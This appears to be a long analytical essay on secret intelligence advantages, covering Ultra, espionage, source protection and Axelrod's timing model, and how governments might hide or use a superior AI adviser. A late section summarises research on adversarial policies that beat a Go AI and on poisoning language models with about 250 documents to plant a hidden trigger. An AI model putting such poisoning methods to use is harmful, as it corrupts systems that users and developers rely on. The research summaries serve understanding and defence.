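Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this database to show that East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. They estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

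The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that were going to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson used two methods to address this in a 2017 version of the study. One counted only information from informants already active at the start of the period, and the other used cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects. They also checked the productivity gap between West Germany and other rich countries, which East German spying should not have affected, and found no effect.

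The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In the 2017 version, the average gap between West and East was 189%, and without espionage it would have been an estimated 6.3 percentage points wider. By that estimate, espionage lowered the ratio by two or three per cent, far less than the published figure. The estimated effect was much larger in electronics, where the gap was 416% and would have been 562% without espionage.

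Comparing industries also cannot show what East Germany would have achieved by putting the same people and money into its own research. The 2017 version finds that espionage tended to crowd out that research. It cites the historian Kristie Macrakis, who judges the Stasi's technical espionage a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness science needs.

Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, and it was greatest in industries already close to the West German level. A stolen design is most useful to engineers who could almost have produced it themselves. East Germany presented its first one-megabit memory chip in 1988, when Japanese companies were already mass-producing them. Espionage slowed the country's decline (grade 2) but did not prevent its end in 1990.

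### Trading on secret coups

An information advantage might be expected to compound in markets, since a trader can reinvest each gain. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, studied share prices around secret decisions to overthrow the governments of Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile. Each government had taken property from foreign companies or threatened to, so the companies stood to gain from a coup. They used declassified documents to identify 22 dates on which officials secretly approved, funded or cancelled an operation, or carried out part of one.

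It then compared the companies' returns with those expected from general market movements. A company that had lost all its assets would have gained 9.4% in the four days after an authorisation. The companies in the sample had lost 17.9% of their value on average, so the typical gain was about 1.6%. In the four countries where the coups succeeded, the secret decisions raised share prices about three times as much as the coups themselves did.

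The effect is unlikely to be a coincidence. It disappeared when Dube and colleagues moved the dates forwards or backwards by five to forty days. Similar companies with nothing at stake did not gain, and when officials secretly called off an operation, the affected shares fell. There was no effect for Cuba, perhaps because many people already expected an invasion. President Kennedy is said to have complained that Castro didn't need spies in the United States because he could read the newspapers.

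But the study cannot show who was trading, because trades by officials, company directors and brokers who had only heard a rumour would all affect prices in the same way. It also cannot show whether the prospect of profit influenced any decision to overthrow a government. It covers only five countries, and the effect is clear in just three of them.

The profits were also modest. By rough arithmetic, a trader who knew about all 22 decisions and traded a typical company's shares for four days each time would have earned about 42% on top of ordinary returns (1.016 multiplied by itself 22 times is about 1.42), or less than 2% a year over some twenty years. Borrowing money or choosing the companies with the most at stake would have earned more. But the knowledge only made people richer. Carrying out a coup took money, agents and cooperative soldiers, so the traders' knowledge was grade 0 as a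 source of political power.

### Trading by congressional leaders

Members of the US Congress also learn some things before other investors do, but most of them do not seem to profit from it. Eggers and Hainmueller, in *Capitol Losses*, reinterpreted earlier studies that had credited members with remarkably good timing, added data on trades from 2004 to 2008, and found mediocre results. Chen and Sacerdote (2026), in *Capital in the Capitol*, found that members' portfolios at best matched the market between 2012 and 2023. The timing of their trades tended to follow the mood of small investors on social media.

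Party leaders may be an exception. Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, took 20 members of Congress who traded shares both before and after becoming leaders, and matched each with an ordinary member of similar age, seniority and party. Both groups picked stocks badly before the promotions. Afterward, the leaders outperformed their matched colleagues by 47 percentage points a year. This is consistent with the other studies, because 20 people barely affect an average over hundreds.

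This figure needs caution because it is so large and comes from so few people. It measures how the shares did over the year after a trade, not how fast the leaders' fortunes grew. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* adds that weak rules let politicians be strategic about what they disclose, which limits what any study of disclosed trades can show.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from information. In their summary *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance*, Wei and Zhou report that companies were more likely to face investigations or hearings after leaders sold their shares in them, which suggests that the leaders knew in advance. But companies whose shares the leaders bought later won more federal contracts, including no-bid contracts, and the leader's party became more likely to vote for bills that helped those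 companies. The trading records cannot show whether leaders foresaw these decisions or helped to bring them about.

The leaders' trades were most profitable when their own party controlled their chamber of Congress. Power seems to have brought them the information, rather than the reverse. The trading is grade 0 on the scale of effect, since these members had been poor investors until they became leaders.

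## What it costs to keep a source secret

Decades of secret access brought so little power partly because holders could not use everything they learned without revealing the source. The British had to act on decrypted Italian messages to benefit from them, but if they had sunk every supply ship the messages mentioned, the Italians would probably have changed the cipher.

### When to risk a source

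*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod 1979) treats this dilemma as a problem of timing. A leader who has broken an enemy's code, or who has a spy or double agent, must decide whether to risk that source on today's event or save it for one that may matter more. Britain faced this choice with its double agents. Hinsley says that because the British were reading the German secret service's messages, they caught every German spy who arrived in the country, and they made some of them send false reports home. An agent who told one enormous lie might never be believed again, so it made sense to save the biggest lie for the invasion of Normandy.

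In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev later adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. Each year the holder sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use the source. It knows how likely each level of stakes is in later years, but not which will occur. It uses the source whenever the stakes reach some threshold.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The stakes this year |
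| T | The threshold: the holder acts if s is at least T |
| Pr(s≥T) | The probability that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year |
| G(T) | The average gain in the years when the holder acts |
| S | Stealth: the probability that the source survives to next year if the holder uses it |
| P | Persistence: the probability that it survives if the holder does not use it |
| w | The discount factor: at 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90% of the same gain now |
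| V | The expected value of having the source, counting all future years |

In a year when the holder acts, it gains G(T) on average and still has the source next year with probability S, which adds wSV. In any other year it gains nothing and still has the source with probability P, which adds wPV. Therefore

V = Pr(s≥T)·(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s≥T))·wPV

and solving for V gives

V = Pr(s≥T)·G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T)·w·(P − S)]

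Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9 and P = 0.8, and using the source halves its chance of surviving, so S = 0.4. If the holder acts on a 3 or more, it acts in two-thirds of years and gains an average of 4.5 each time. The top of the formula is 3, the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and the source is worth 5.77. The table gives the value for every threshold, and for a source with a stealth of 0.8. The last column keeps stealth at 0.4 but replaces the stakes with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

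| Act on a roll of | Stealth 0.4 | Stealth 0.8 | Stealth 0.4, doubling stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 5.47 | **12.50** | 16.41 |
| 2 or more | 5.75 | 11.90 | 17.82 |
| 3 or more | **5.77** | 10.71 | 19.23 |
| 4 or more | 5.43 | 8.93 | **20.29** |
| 5 or more | 4.58 | 6.55 | 20.00 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 3.57 | 15.69 |

Using the source reduces the holder's expected future gains by w(P − S)V. In the first column, that reduction is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so a roll of 2 is not quite worth the risk, but a roll of 3 is. When stealth equals persistence, the reduction is zero, so the holder should use the source every year.

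Rare, very large stakes favour waiting because they raise V, and so raise what a holder loses by using the source on something small. The effect is modest with doubling stakes, where the best policy is to wait for a 4. It is much stronger if five faces of the die are worth 1 and the sixth is worth 100. The source is then worth 49 to a holder who waits for the sixth face, but only 27 to one who acts every year. Axelrod and Iliev think international affairs are like this, since the most important events matter far more than typical ones. A few quiet years are therefore poor evidence that a rival has no secret source. Axelrod adds that leaders may be most overconfident that they can predict their opponents just when the stakes become large.

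Holders rarely have the numbers the formula requires. In September 2010 China halted its exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China supplied 97% of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Axelrod and Iliev consider the halt a mistake, because other countries then invested in their own production and China could not expect the threat to work twice. In 2025, however, China restricted rare-earth exports again during a trade dispute with the United States, and the shortages gave it considerable leverage. The threat had a good deal of stealth in the model's sense, even though everyone had seen China use it.

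### How the Allies protected Ultra

A cover story raises stealth. In the die example, raising stealth from 0.4 to 0.8 more than doubles the value of the source, so a good cover story can justify a lot of effort.

The Allies limited how commanders could use Ultra in order to protect the source. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a top-secret post-war study for the board that oversaw American signals intelligence, reproduces the security rules of March 1944. Under these rules, a "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source. Commanders could not attack a particular ship or position that Ultra had revealed unless they had also sent a patrol or an aircraft to look for it. Their orders to units that had not been told about Ultra could never give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, and pilots could be told only details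 that might have come from another source.

An undated guide released by the NSA gives examples of how to word such orders. If a decrypt says that an enemy unit will leave Height 123 at dusk, the order can be to keep in close contact with the enemy there and attack if he shows signs of withdrawing.

According to Hinsley, before the British attacked any supply ship in the Mediterranean, one of their aircraft or submarines had to sight it and report it by radio, so that the enemy would intercept the report. The crews did not know they had been sent there on purpose. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the area, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft.

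Cover could sometimes be arranged quickly. A US Army review of Ultra in the field, also released by the NSA, describes a decrypt that revealed German vehicles gathering in woods near Marburg. The Americans sent a pilot to look, then attacked, and claimed more than 400 vehicles destroyed by the end of the day. In March 1945 another decrypt showed that two factories were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for the German armies in the west. American bombers destroyed both within hours and hit at least two similar targets nearby as cover.

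### The Zimmermann telegram, Yamamoto and Coventry

Cover is hardest to arrange when the holder needs to publish the answer. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the First World War, and offered to help it recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British code-breakers intercepted his telegram. Like the public warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the telegram could persuade people only if they saw it. But publishing it could show the Germans that Britain was reading their codes, and show the Americans that Britain was tapping their diplomatic cable, which had carried the message.

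The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the telegram to Mexico by commercial telegraph, so the British obtained a copy in Mexico City. Small differences from the original pointed to a leak somewhere in the Americas. The US government then found the coded text in the telegraph company's files, and an American diplomat in London decoded it with British help, so Washington could truthfully say that its own people had done so. Newspapers printed the telegram on 1 March, and the Germans looked for a traitor. The United States declared war five weeks later, though German submarine attacks on American ships were probably a more important cause than the telegram. The cover story delayed Britain by a few weeks, which was minor compared with what was at stake.

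Admiral Nimitz faced a similar choice in April 1943, when American stations intercepted the schedule for a flight to bases in the Solomon Islands by Admiral Yamamoto, who had commanded the Japanese at Midway. According to HistoryNet, Nimitz knew that an ambush could make the Japanese change their code, but thought the risk worthwhile because Japan had nobody of comparable stature. He wanted the attack to "appear fortuitous", and had a cover story that Australian coastwatchers near Rabaul had reported the flight.

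American fighters flew a 600-mile detour to avoid detection and shot down Yamamoto's aircraft. *Operation Vengeance* (Cox, 2018) says the pilots soon guessed where the information had come from. Their loose talk afterwards angered the Navy so much that it downgraded the mission commander's proposed Medal of Honor to a Navy Cross.

The Americans went on reading Japanese naval messages after killing Yamamoto, so the gamble succeeded, but it is less clear that the risk was worth taking. Yamamoto had planned Japan's disastrous Midway operation as well as the attack on Pearl Harbor, and his death mainly hurt Japanese morale. Code-breaking had made the American victory at Midway possible, and the Navy might have needed code-breaking as badly again.

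The most famous story about protecting a source is probably false. On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers killed more than 500 people in Coventry. In the story, Churchill knew the target from decrypted Enigma messages and let the city burn so that the Germans would not suspect their messages were being read. McIver (2002), in *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence*, treats the claim as a myth and traces it to three books, by F. W. Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson.

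Decrypts had shown that a big raid was coming, but not that Coventry was the target. The Week's *Did Churchill sacrifice a city to protect a secret?* cites code-breakers who worked on the relevant Enigma key and failed to solve it that day. Churchill had London's air defences strengthened, which would have been odd if he knew the bombers were going to Coventry. Hinsley also finds no substance in claims that Ultra was valuable during the Blitz. Some accounts say that the radio beams guiding the bombers revealed the target that afternoon. But the British could have acted on the beams without exposing Enigma, so these accounts don't support the story that Churchill sacrificed Coventry to protect the secret.

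The better-documented sacrifices were smaller and more routine. For instance, Oehlen thinks the Allies sank fewer U-boats than they could have because they were protecting Ultra.

### Few readers, slow delivery and no outside checks

Secrecy also made Ultra less useful to Allied forces. At an American headquarters, the rules normally limited it to the commander, a few senior staff officers and their deputies. Headquarters below army level did not usually receive it. During the Normandy campaign, a captured German pilot told an American fighter wing that his unit was based near a town called Essay. The wing's intelligence officer, who was not cleared for Ultra, knew of an airfield at Lessay but none at Essay, and recommended bombing Lessay. The raid did not go ahead because an officer at a higher headquarters remembered one decrypt that placed German fighters at Essay and another showing that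 the Germans had ploughed up the field at Lessay.

American secrecy had been even tighter before Pearl Harbor. USCIB quotes the congressional committee that investigated the attack, which complained that officials had treated their breaking of the Japanese codes as more important than the contents of the messages. As a result, many policy-makers in Washington knew nothing of the most relevant information about Japan.

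Disguising the source also caused problems. Until late 1943 the British passed off many decrypts as reports from secret agents. Some readers guessed the real source and sometimes used the information carelessly. Others threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels".

Security also slowed delivery. Special units attached to each headquarters received and deciphered the Ultra signals. The units serving armies had to use one-time pads, a very secure method of encipherment by hand, and could handle at most a third of the traffic that a unit with a machine could. The rule dated from North Africa, where the enemy might have overrun an army headquarters. It stayed in force in western Europe, where the NSA's review found little danger of that. Some air and ground headquarters shared a unit, so an officer had to drive over to collect the messages and could do so only once a day.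 In July 1942 the authorities made a rare exception and let code-breakers in Cairo decrypt one valuable key, because sending everything through England took too long.

Outsiders could not check a secret source's answers, and this drawback is the easiest to overlook. The French First Army, which fought under American command but had no access to Ultra, protested for about six months that American estimates of the Germans facing it were far too low. The French believed the enemy had four times their own strength, and the Americans put it at about a quarter. The Americans could not show them the evidence. The Americans were right, but if they had misread a decrypt, the French could not have pointed out the mistake.

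Even cleared officers could not always judge what they were reading, because the signals did not show whether a map reference came from the German text or from an informed guess at Bletchley. The review also warns that officers who handled Ultra could easily lose touch with other evidence and assume that they would learn everything from Ultra.

### Hiding a question-answering AI

The source of a good plan is easier to hide than the source of a well-placed ambush. If a navy keeps finding a rival's hidden submarines, the rival will look for a leak. But if a government makes an offer that splits a hostile coalition, skilled diplomats could explain it. Rivals can see an invention once its owner uses it, and they may copy it, but they cannot tell from a better missile interceptor whether a person or an AI designed it.

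Of the answers an AI might give, those that reveal hidden facts are most like Ultra. Suppose an AI locates submarines by combining fishing boats' sonar records with port traffic. A rival who works this out can restrict access to the records, and the holder loses that method. But the holder can ask the AI for another, an option the Allies did not have with Enigma. Because the holder can replace lost methods, it risks less by using any one of them.

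A run of unlikely successes may still reveal the adviser. Suppose a competent government wins half of its diplomatic gambles, and one with a superb AI wins 95%. A rival initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the government has such an AI. Each success multiplies the rival's odds by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After seven straight successes the rival should put the chance at nearly 50%, and after ten at about 86%.

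The holder can hide its source by using the AI less. If the holder follows the AI's advice in a random half of its gambles and does as well as an ordinary government in the rest, it wins 72.5% overall. This halves its gain, but the evidence against it builds up nearly five times more slowly on average. A holder that wants to stay hidden therefore does better with many small advantages than with a few years of perfect results.

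People can also explain away suspicious statistics. Hinsley notes that in the Atlantic, the number of U-boats at sea was rising while the number of convoys they sighted was falling. The British encouraged the Germans to blame a miraculous radar, and they did. A government known to have the best AI would find it harder to mislead a rival this way, since the rival would suspect the AI first. But such a government also has less to hide. Because rivals cannot switch its AI off, the AI may have high stealth in Axelrod's sense even though everyone knows about it.

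Persistence is likely to be the bigger problem. Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for unknown software flaws, each flaw becomes less likely to stay secret, so its holder should use it sooner. Competing AI developers likewise make exclusive access less likely to last. Suppose that using the AI does not endanger its secrecy, but there is a 60% chance each year that a rival catches up. In the die example, stealth and persistence are then both 0.4, and the AI is worth 5.47 even though its holder can use it every year. That is slightly less than the 5.77 for the source that was more likely to last but that its holder had to use sparingly. A holder with a short lead should therefore use its AI early and often, unlike the holders of Ultra, who often had to wait.

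A secret AI would avoid some of Ultra's internal problems. It could answer in seconds and would not need thousands of code-breakers who might talk. But the soldiers and officials who carried out its plans would still need orders that made sense to them, and some would guess where those orders came from, as Yamamoto's attackers did.

An AI's answers could be harder to check than Ultra's were. Code-breakers who doubted a translation could go back to the German text, but an AI's forecast has no original to compare it with. The holder could test a design by building it, or ask the AI for evidence that people could verify separately. But the holder could not ask outside experts to look for the AI's weaknesses without revealing that the AI existed, and so might discover some weaknesses only when a plan failed.

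## How opponents adapt

A holder who uses a source sparingly can delay an opponent's response but cannot rule it out. The opponent can close the leak, feed the source false information, fight the effects without finding the cause, or acquire a source of its own. Between them, Britain and Germany tried all of these in the Second World War, often without knowing what they were responding to.

### The U-boat cipher of 1942

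At the beginning of February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a separate cipher, and Bletchley Park could not read it for ten months. The navy did not know that the British had been reading the old one. According to *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, by Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, the navy made the change because U-boat radio traffic had grown from 192 messages a day in 1939 to 473 in 1941, and it did not want to encipher so many with the same settings.

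| Period | Bletchley's access to U-boat messages | Share of North Atlantic convoys that U-boats found |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | Almost immediate | 4% |
| Rest of 1941 | Short delays | 18% |
| July to December 1942 | None until December | 34% |
| January 1943 | Often immediate | 20% |

The number of U-boats does not explain this pattern. About 24 were operating on the convoy routes in the second half of 1942, hardly more than there had been a year earlier, and by January 1943 there were 40. But the Allies also made the U-boats' search easier in 1942. Behrens (1954), in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*, quotes the war diary of the German submarine command, which called it "quite inexplicable" that convoys had kept to almost the same routes for six months. These repeated routes probably caused some of the rise to 34%.

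The blackout also did not cause all the losses blamed on it. U-boats sank well over a hundred ships in June 1942, and Keegan (2007), in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, puts the peak of German advantage in this period. But until July most U-boats were hunting alone off the American coast and needed few radio orders, so there was less for Bletchley to read. The British could also still read the messages of the vessels that escorted U-boats out of port, so they knew how many were at sea, if not where.

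The Germans changed the cipher again in March 1943, when they began using a fourth rotor on their machines. Bletchley feared another long blackout but solved the problem in about ten days. The Germans had used only a small part of what the new machine could do, and had let the old and new systems overlap.

Sending fewer messages protected the U-boats better. From the second half of 1944 they operated singly and made many more of their own decisions, and Allied information about them shrank alarmingly. Some also received individual ciphers, and the Allies broke none of these until April 1945. By then the U-boats were achieving little, and they had given up the pack attacks that had made them dangerous to convoys.

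### Malta and the supply convoys

In late 1941 the British were using decrypts to sink the ships that supplied Rommel. O'Hara, in *Four Victories*, reports that Italy sent 43 ships to Africa between 18 November and 13 December, of which 14 arrived, the British sank 16, and the rest turned back. The Italians bombed Malta more often, split up their convoys, loaded supplies onto warships and submarines, and finally sent battleships as escorts. None of this helped at first, and the British received 21 decrypts about a single convoy operation in mid-December.

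According to Hinsley, the aircraft and U-boats that Germany then sent to the Mediterranean cancelled out the value of the decrypts. O'Hara thinks the balance had shifted before the aircraft had much effect. On the night of 18 December 1941, the British cruisers based at Malta ran into a minefield that the Italians had laid more than seven months earlier. A few hours later, Italian frogmen crippled two British battleships in Alexandria harbour. The frogmen's submarine had left port on 3 December, before the worst of the Italian losses, so the attack was not a response to those losses.

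O'Hara's chronology is convincing for the first weeks, but the German bombing of Malta helps to explain why the British did not recover. By the end of March 1942, German aircraft had largely neutralised the island. In the nine months before December 1941, 80.6% of the Axis supplies shipped to Africa arrived. In the nine months after, 90.2% did, although Bletchley was reading the Italian shipping cipher throughout.

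But the air corps that Germany sent to Sicily came from Russia, where the army badly needed it for the attack on Moscow, according to *Il Mediterraneo quale elemento del Potere Marittimo*, the proceedings of a 1996 conference. The response also worked only until the British resupplied Malta. The decrypts then became useful again, and in October 1942 they helped the British sink 45% of the cargo sent to Rommel. An opponent can fight the effects of a source it knows nothing about, but it may have to keep committing resources for as long as the source survives.

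### Germany's own code-breakers

The German navy had a code-breaking service of its own, the B-Dienst. By December 1942 it was reading 80% of the messages in the cipher that the Allies used for Atlantic convoys, according to Keegan. But even in the B-Dienst's best months, in early 1943, only 6 to 10% of these decrypts arrived in time to use.

Convoy ON 166 shows what happened when each side could read the other's messages. On 18 February 1943 the B-Dienst found the convoy's position, and the U-boats formed a long line across its path. Bletchley read the order the next day, and the Allies sent the convoy south. The B-Dienst then decrypted a new position, and four more U-boats extended the line. Bletchley did not read that order until 20 February, when a U-boat had already found the convoy. In six days the U-boats sank 15 ships and lost two U-boats.

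Behrens, working for the US Navy, tried to measure what the B-Dienst was worth. The study covers 266 North Atlantic convoys between July 1942 and March 1944, and counts 39 as compromised because the German war diary mentions using a decrypt against them. To compare the two groups, Behrens calculated how much sea a U-boat effectively searched in a day. If U-boats spend T boat-days in an area A that contains N convoys on average, and make C contacts, then

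Q = C × A / (N × T)

is the effective search rate. It was 3,950 square miles a day against compromised convoys and 1,900 against the others. At 1,900, the U-boats would have made 78 contacts in the whole period instead of 91. At 2.56 ships sunk per contact, they would have sunk 199 ships instead of 263, so German code-breaking cost the Allies about 64 ships.

This estimate depends heavily on the baseline, which is the rate against uncompromised convoys. A pack that the German command sent after a compromised convoy was not available to find another, which lowered the baseline and made decrypts look more valuable. In the second half of 1942, when the Germans had compromised only 3% of convoys, the rate against the others was 2,500. If that rate had applied throughout, the U-boats would have made about 103 contacts without decrypts, more than they actually made with them. It is probably too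 high for 1943, when the Allies had more aircraft and more varied routes.

The Allies were slow to close their own leak. The sudden moves against ON 166 made American code-breakers suspicious, but they had no proof until May. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a US Navy history, explains that a careful enemy disguises what it has decrypted, so its information could nearly always have come from another source. The analysts also lacked the convoy orders they needed for comparison, and doubted that anyone had a complete file of them. The proof finally came from three German messages containing information that they could trace to particular Allied dispatches. The Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June.

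By then the U-boats had already withdrawn from the North Atlantic. When they returned in September, their search rate was about two-thirds of what it had been in late 1942, but each boat sank ships at less than a fifth of the earlier rate. Better escorts and aircraft must therefore have caused much of the drop in sinkings. The B-Dienst had partly broken the new cipher by September, but learned little of use from it.

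Germany's own codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, gave it less knowledge than the Allies had. It could follow convoys, but the Allies sent their most important operational plans in machine ciphers that it never broke. As far as the US Navy's historians could tell, Germany never had reliable warning of a major Allied landing.

### The American attaché in Cairo

Rommel had a comparable source of intelligence for part of the desert war. In the autumn of 1941 Italian agents opened a safe in the US embassy in Rome, photographed a codebook and put it back. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein* (2022), this let the Axis read the long reports on British strength, plans and mistakes that Colonel Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo, sent to Washington.

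In *The Lost Keys to El Alamein*, the German code-breaker Flicke describes how quickly the Germans could use an intercepted message. A message about planned commando raids on Axis airfields left Cairo at eight in the morning. The Germans had deciphered it by ten, and Rommel had it by half past eleven, about twelve hours before the raids. Most of the raids failed. Flicke attributes nearly all of Rommel's successes to Fellers's reports, but the CIA's editor considers that an exaggeration.

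The British found the leak because they were reading Enigma. From April 1942, the German messages they decrypted kept referring to a "good source" in Cairo. Margaret Storey, a Bletchley analyst whose job was to look for signs of enemy code-breaking, at first suspected a spy. On 10 June, a decrypt described British training as inferior "according to American ideas", which suggested that the source was an American report. Washington initially replied that Fellers no longer used the suspect code. It ordered him to change codes on 17 June, but the telegraph company failed to send the message for a week.

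The delay may have hurt Rommel more than the British. One of the last reports he received said that it was a good time to take the Nile delta. He advanced into Egypt on 23 June, and a day or two later the reports stopped. At El Alamein on 1 July, his infantry ran into a South African division he had not known was there. Rommel was also very short of tanks and fuel, so he might have failed anyway. But he had taken the gamble partly because he was used to knowing what the British would do.

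### Double agents before Normandy

Fellers's reports were useful to Rommel because they were honest, whereas Germany's agents in Britain were deceiving it. MI5, the British security service, controlled them through a system called Double Cross, and the agents it had turned sent a great deal of true but harmless information to earn the Germans' trust. The best known was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He invented 27 sub-agents, and Germany paid for the whole network.

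In 1944 the agents helped to persuade the Germans that the main invasion would come near Calais. On 9 June, three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo reported that the landings were a diversion. The Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks, and later awarded him the Iron Cross. Germany in effect had an adviser with a good record who was under enemy control. Such an adviser is worse than none, because its past accuracy makes its owner more likely to follow a false answer when the stakes are highest.

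The deception was not complete. According to Hinsley, decrypts from the second half of May showed the Germans beginning to think that the coast between Le Havre and Cherbourg was a likely target, perhaps the main one. They sent reinforcements there, and the Allies changed their plans for one of the landings just in time. Calais was also the obvious place to expect an invasion, since the crossing is shortest there, so the agents mainly encouraged an existing belief.

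Few deceivers have had conditions as good as the British had. They controlled the German agents in Britain, German aircraft could see little of what was happening in England, and Ultra showed whether the Germans believed the lies. Without Ultra, the British would have had to guess which false reports were working.

### Trading strategies after publication

The wartime cases show that opponents adapt, but not how much of an advantage typically survives. One measurement comes from finance. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 company characteristics that researchers had found to predict share returns. They compared the returns from trading on each characteristic during the period the original study covered, after that period ended, and after the study was published.

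Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 1% a month would have earned about 0.74% and then 0.42%. Most traders had not yet read the research during the first period, so that drop is a rough upper limit on how much of the original return was a fluke. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the strategy and traded on it. Returns fell less for shares that were risky or expensive to trade.

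Competition does not always follow publication. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, tested 241 such strategies in 39 stock markets and found that returns declined reliably after publication only in the United States. Rivals apparently remove an advantage only if they know about it, have the money to compete and find it worth the trouble. A holder who keeps its method secret should lose less of its advantage than these traders did, though rivals may still discover it independently, as they may with AI.

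### Whether AI will favour deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help deception as much as detection. He is responding to the fear that AI could find all of a rival's missile launchers and submarines, allowing them to be destroyed in a first strike. An AI has to infer their locations from incomplete evidence, much of which the rival controls. The rival can also use AI to design and coordinate decoys and false signals.

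A country planning a first strike also needs to find almost every weapon, while its rival only has to leave enough doubt about whether it has. If an AI correctly locates each of 100 launchers 95% of the time, five survive on average. If the rival adds four convincing decoys for each launcher, the attacker has 500 targets to hit instead of 100.

Lieber and Press (2017) make the best case on the other side in *The New Era of Counterforce*, arguing that varied and persistent sensors have made hiding much harder than it was in the Cold War. A decoy now has to fool radar, infrared cameras and eavesdroppers for weeks. If it had an even chance of fooling any one sensor, it would fool five independent ones only about 3% of the time. The disagreement is largely about whether the sensors would be independent in practice, because a single AI that interprets all five could misread their data in the same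 way.

Great skill does not by itself protect an AI from being fooled. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program was weak by ordinary standards, but after practising against KataGo it won more than 97% of their games. If only one government can use an AI, that government's rivals cannot practise against it, so exclusive access protects the adviser from deception, at least until someone steals a copy.

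Rivals can still tamper with an AI's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in a language model. About the same number worked on the largest model they tested and on one a twentieth of its size. The fault only made the models produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared. Making an AI give convincing but false advice on one subject is much harder.

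Studies disagree on how often chatbots repeat disinformation. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by a network of pro-Russian websites, and the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found disinformation in only 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots. They think it appears mainly on subjects that reliable sources have written little about.

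An AI looking for hidden weapons would be in a similar position, since most of the evidence comes from the people hiding them. Geist's argument is strong for questions like this, especially if a single mistake could be disastrous. It is weaker for forecasts that draw on many sources, and weakest for inventions, because a rival can't alter the laws of physics and the holder can test the design.

### How long the advantages lasted

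| Advantage | How long it lasted | What ended it | Did the losing side know the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain reads the U-boat cipher, from June 1941 | 8 months | A new cipher, introduced because of heavy traffic | No |
| Britain uses decrypts against Rommel's supply ships, from mid-1941 | About 6 months, then again from August 1942 | Mines, frogmen and German bombers | No |
| Germany reads the Allied convoy cipher, from 1942 | Nearly 18 months, with a gap | A new cipher | Yes |
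| Germany reads Fellers's reports | 6 months and 11 days, by HistoryNet's count | A new code | Yes |
| Britain reads the U-boat cipher again, from December 1942 | 29 months, with short gaps | Germany's surrender | No |

Most of these advantages lasted between six and eighteen months. The exception is the last, which the Germans failed to end despite plenty of warning. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, another US Navy history, describes how they kept explaining the warnings in other ways, usually by radar. When an agent in the United States reported in August 1943 that the Americans were reading U-boat messages, the naval staff thought it very improbable, though they ordered a check.

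In early 1944 the Allies sank two German supply ships in a remote part of the Indian Ocean within about a month. A U-boat captain who saw the second sinking reported that the supply meetings must have been "systematically compromised". Within 48 hours the German navy began sending out emergency cipher settings based on the names of crew members. This would have stopped someone relying on a stolen list of keys, but it did not keep out the Allied code-breakers. An investigation then concluded that direction finding and the study of radio traffic could explain the losses.

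Other Germans were more suspicious. *Der Fall Wicher*, an article released by the NSA, says that by 1944 they acted as if the Allies were reading Enigma, and banned its use for secret information and operational orders. But they suspected traitors or captured keys, and never lost confidence in their teleprinter cipher, which Bletchley was also reading.

An opponent that misunderstands the cause of its losses can still fight the effects, as Germany did at Malta, and can build a source of its own. It will struggle to close the leak except by accident, and it cannot plan to feed false information to a source it does not know about. An opponent that does not realise it is in a contest may not respond at all. Many governments that bought rigged machines from Crypto AG did not think of the United States as an adversary, and the operation lasted for decades. Their losses were harder to notice than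 sunken ships, because their negotiations went only slightly worse than they might have. The main protection in such cases is routine precautions that a government can take without suspecting anyone, such as changing its ciphers on a schedule or making some choices at random.

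## Why leaders and organisations leave accurate advice unused

The holder of a superior source of advice gains nothing if nobody acts on the answers, even if it keeps the source secret and stays ahead of its opponents. Governments have failed at each of the five stages of using good advice: getting it to someone with the authority to act, believing it, interpreting it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision.

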